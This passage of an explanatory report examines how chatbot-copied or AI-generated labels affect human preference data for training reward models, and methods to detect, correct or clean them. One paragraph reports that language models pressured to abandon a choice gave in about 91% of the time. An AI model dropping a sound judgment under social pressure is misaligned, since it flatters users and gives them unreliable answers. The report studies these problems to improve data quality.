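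The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Wu found that swapping the 30% of pairs on which the reward model was most confident left the signal largely intact, while swapping the 30% on which it was least confident nearly destroyed the signal. AI labels may also do harm mainly on low-confidence pairs. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models agree less with people on tasks where people agree less with each other. If preference labels follow the same pattern, labels copied from a chatbot will differ from human ones mostly on close calls. Wu's percentages are therefore a rough guide to random errors and could understate the harm from annotators who all consult the same chatbot.

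### Finding copied labels without an answer key

A company can't check preference labels against correct answers, since the labels are supposed to reveal what people prefer. It can instead compare annotators' labels with each other, an approach called peer prediction. Rewarding agreement alone fails when many annotators use AI, because two people who copy the same chatbot agree almost perfectly.

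Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, get around this by having the company ask a language model the same questions. They then compare annotators only within sets of questions that the model answered the same way. Each annotator gains points for agreeing with another annotator on the same question and loses points when the two give matching answers to different questions.

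For example, among the pairs for which the model chose answer A, an annotator who copied the model also chose A nearly every time. Within this group, their choices therefore match a colleague's about as often on different questions as on the same one. If both rates are 60%, the score is zero. An annotator who read the answers will have noticed some pairs where B was better, and colleagues who read them will have noticed many of the same pairs. If that annotator's choices match colleagues' choices 70% of the time on the same question and 55% of the time on different questions, the score is 0.15.

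Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons by Prolific workers, after replacing some workers with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common response. Its average AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four simpler methods. It was also more dependable than the older methods, some of which did worse than chance in the worst tenth of the trials.

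With an AUC of 0.85 and the same assumptions as for the cognitive tasks, a threshold that rejected 5% of honest workers would still pass about 57% of cheaters. In the example with 35% non-human labels, applying this threshold would reduce the non-human share only to about 24%.

The method works best when the company queries the same model the cheaters use. Its mathematical guarantee covers people who copy an AI or guess on some questions, but not someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the AI's. Honest annotators with unusual tastes are also at risk, because they agree with their colleagues less often and a method based on agreement may score them closer to the cheaters. A company that used the method to exclude people could shrink a minority's share of the labels, as a biased detector does.

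### Correcting labels instead of rejecting them

A company that openly uses AI judges can measure their bias and subtract it. Xia and colleagues do this by having the AI label a small set of pairs that also have trusted human labels. The difference between the two sets of labels gives an estimate of the AI's bias.

Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 72% of the pairs in a large collection. On the trusted pairs, it prefers the longer answer 70% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time, a difference of 15 points. Subtracting that difference from 72% gives a corrected estimate of 57% for the large collection. Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the quantity that the chatbot's training minimises. They also adjust for differences between the answers in the two sets.

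In a dialogue test, researchers flipped 40% of the labels and restored the true label for a fifth of the pairs. A chatbot trained on the mixture in the ordinary way beat the reference answers 55.3% of the time. With the correction, it won 67.1% of the time, close to the 68.0% with all the true labels. But the flips were random, so this result provides little evidence about consistent bias.

A second test was more realistic because the bad labels came from a small language model with its own tendencies. The correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when only trusted labels were used. But a larger language model, not humans, supplied the trusted labels, and it also judged the results. The test shows that the method can move a chatbot from one model's preferences towards another's, which is encouraging but doesn't establish how well the method recovers people's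 preferences.

The correction also assumes that the trusted labels are human. If 35% of them came from the same kind of AI judge, the measured bias in the example would be 9.75 points instead of 15, and about a third of the bias would remain after the correction. Excluding AI from this small set therefore matters far more than excluding it from the large one. With only a few hundred labels to collect, a company can use strict measures, such as having people work in a supervised room.

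Data cleaning is cheaper because it needs no new human labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. The method that produced the highest-scoring chatbots on all four used six existing reward models and removed a label when more than half of them disagreed with it. On Anthropic's dataset, this raised the chatbot's average answer score from 6.00 to 7.29.

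Reversing the suspect labels was riskier than removing them. On a safety dataset, removing them by majority vote raised the score from 6.32 to 8.48, but reversing them lowered it to 3.18. Several other methods also did worse than no cleaning.

None of these methods tests whether a label came from a human. A committee of reward models removes choices that existing reward models rate as unlikely, so it will probably keep a label copied from a chatbot with conventional preferences and may remove an unusual person's sincere choice. Yeh and Li also scored the chatbots with another reward model and with GPT-4o, which may share the committee's preferences. Their results are good evidence that cleaning removes errors by the standards of current models, but weaker evidence that it brings a chatbot closer to what people want.

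### When AI help improves a label

A filter that rejected every annotator who used AI could also remove the best labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators check preference data in three ways, then trained a reward model on each result. The starting model averaged 71.0 points across a set of standard tests. The score rose by 0.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had a language model's notes on what a good answer would need, and by 3.2 under the full procedure, which let them use search engines and AI assistants.

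The three batches of data already differed in quality by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided checking could be chance, but the gain from the full procedure is too large for that. Annotators still had to make the final judgment themselves, and the rules prohibited leaving the labelling entirely to a language model. When language models checked the data alone, the score rose by only 0.1, though they did better when they could see similar examples that people had labelled.

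Liu, Zeng and colleagues then used their human-checked labels to guide the automatic selection of 26 million pairs. This extends a small amount of human work to many more pairs, but a mistake in the human-checked set can also affect many other labels.

The gains probably depend on what the labels are for. Several of the tests measured whether the reward model could recognise correct mathematics, working code or true statements. An annotator who runs the code will label it more accurately than one who guesses. But AI help may not improve a label about which of two condolence messages is kinder, because the company is paying for the annotator's own reaction, and a chatbot's advice may replace it.

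Human labels also have weaknesses. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, language models agreed with the original human annotators about as often as those annotators agreed with each other. A group of 165 online workers in the United States agreed with the annotators less often, even though the researchers had blocked pasting and screened for bots. For that kind of task, keeping the online workers and filtering out the language models would have made the labels less reliable.

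People also don't always remember what they chose. Wu asked 50 Prolific participants to compare pairs of answers and explain their choices, but sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet. This shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a label records what the annotator wanted, though the original choice may still have reflected a real preference that the annotator forgot.

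AI judges were no steadier than people. When Wu pressured 13 language models to abandon a choice, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. Replacing people with AI would therefore still produce unstable labels, though of a different kind.

Veselovsky and Ribeiro suggest deciding whether AI use is a problem by asking whether the data should represent human behaviour, preferences or opinions, and whether the differences between people matter. In their data, the summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept more of the abstract's key terms than the others did (40% against 31%) but were also much more alike. A company might welcome them if it only wants good summaries, but should exclude them if it wants to know how people summarise.

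To label a preference, an annotator often has to check a fact and then decide which answer is more helpful. A detector that looks for AI use can't distinguish an annotator who asks a chatbot whether a date is right from one who asks it which answer to choose. The company collecting the labels could instead ask for the annotator's own choice first, then let them consult an AI and record whether they change their mind. An annotator could still secretly consult a chatbot before the first choice, but would have less reason to if the company paid for the time an honest judgment takes.
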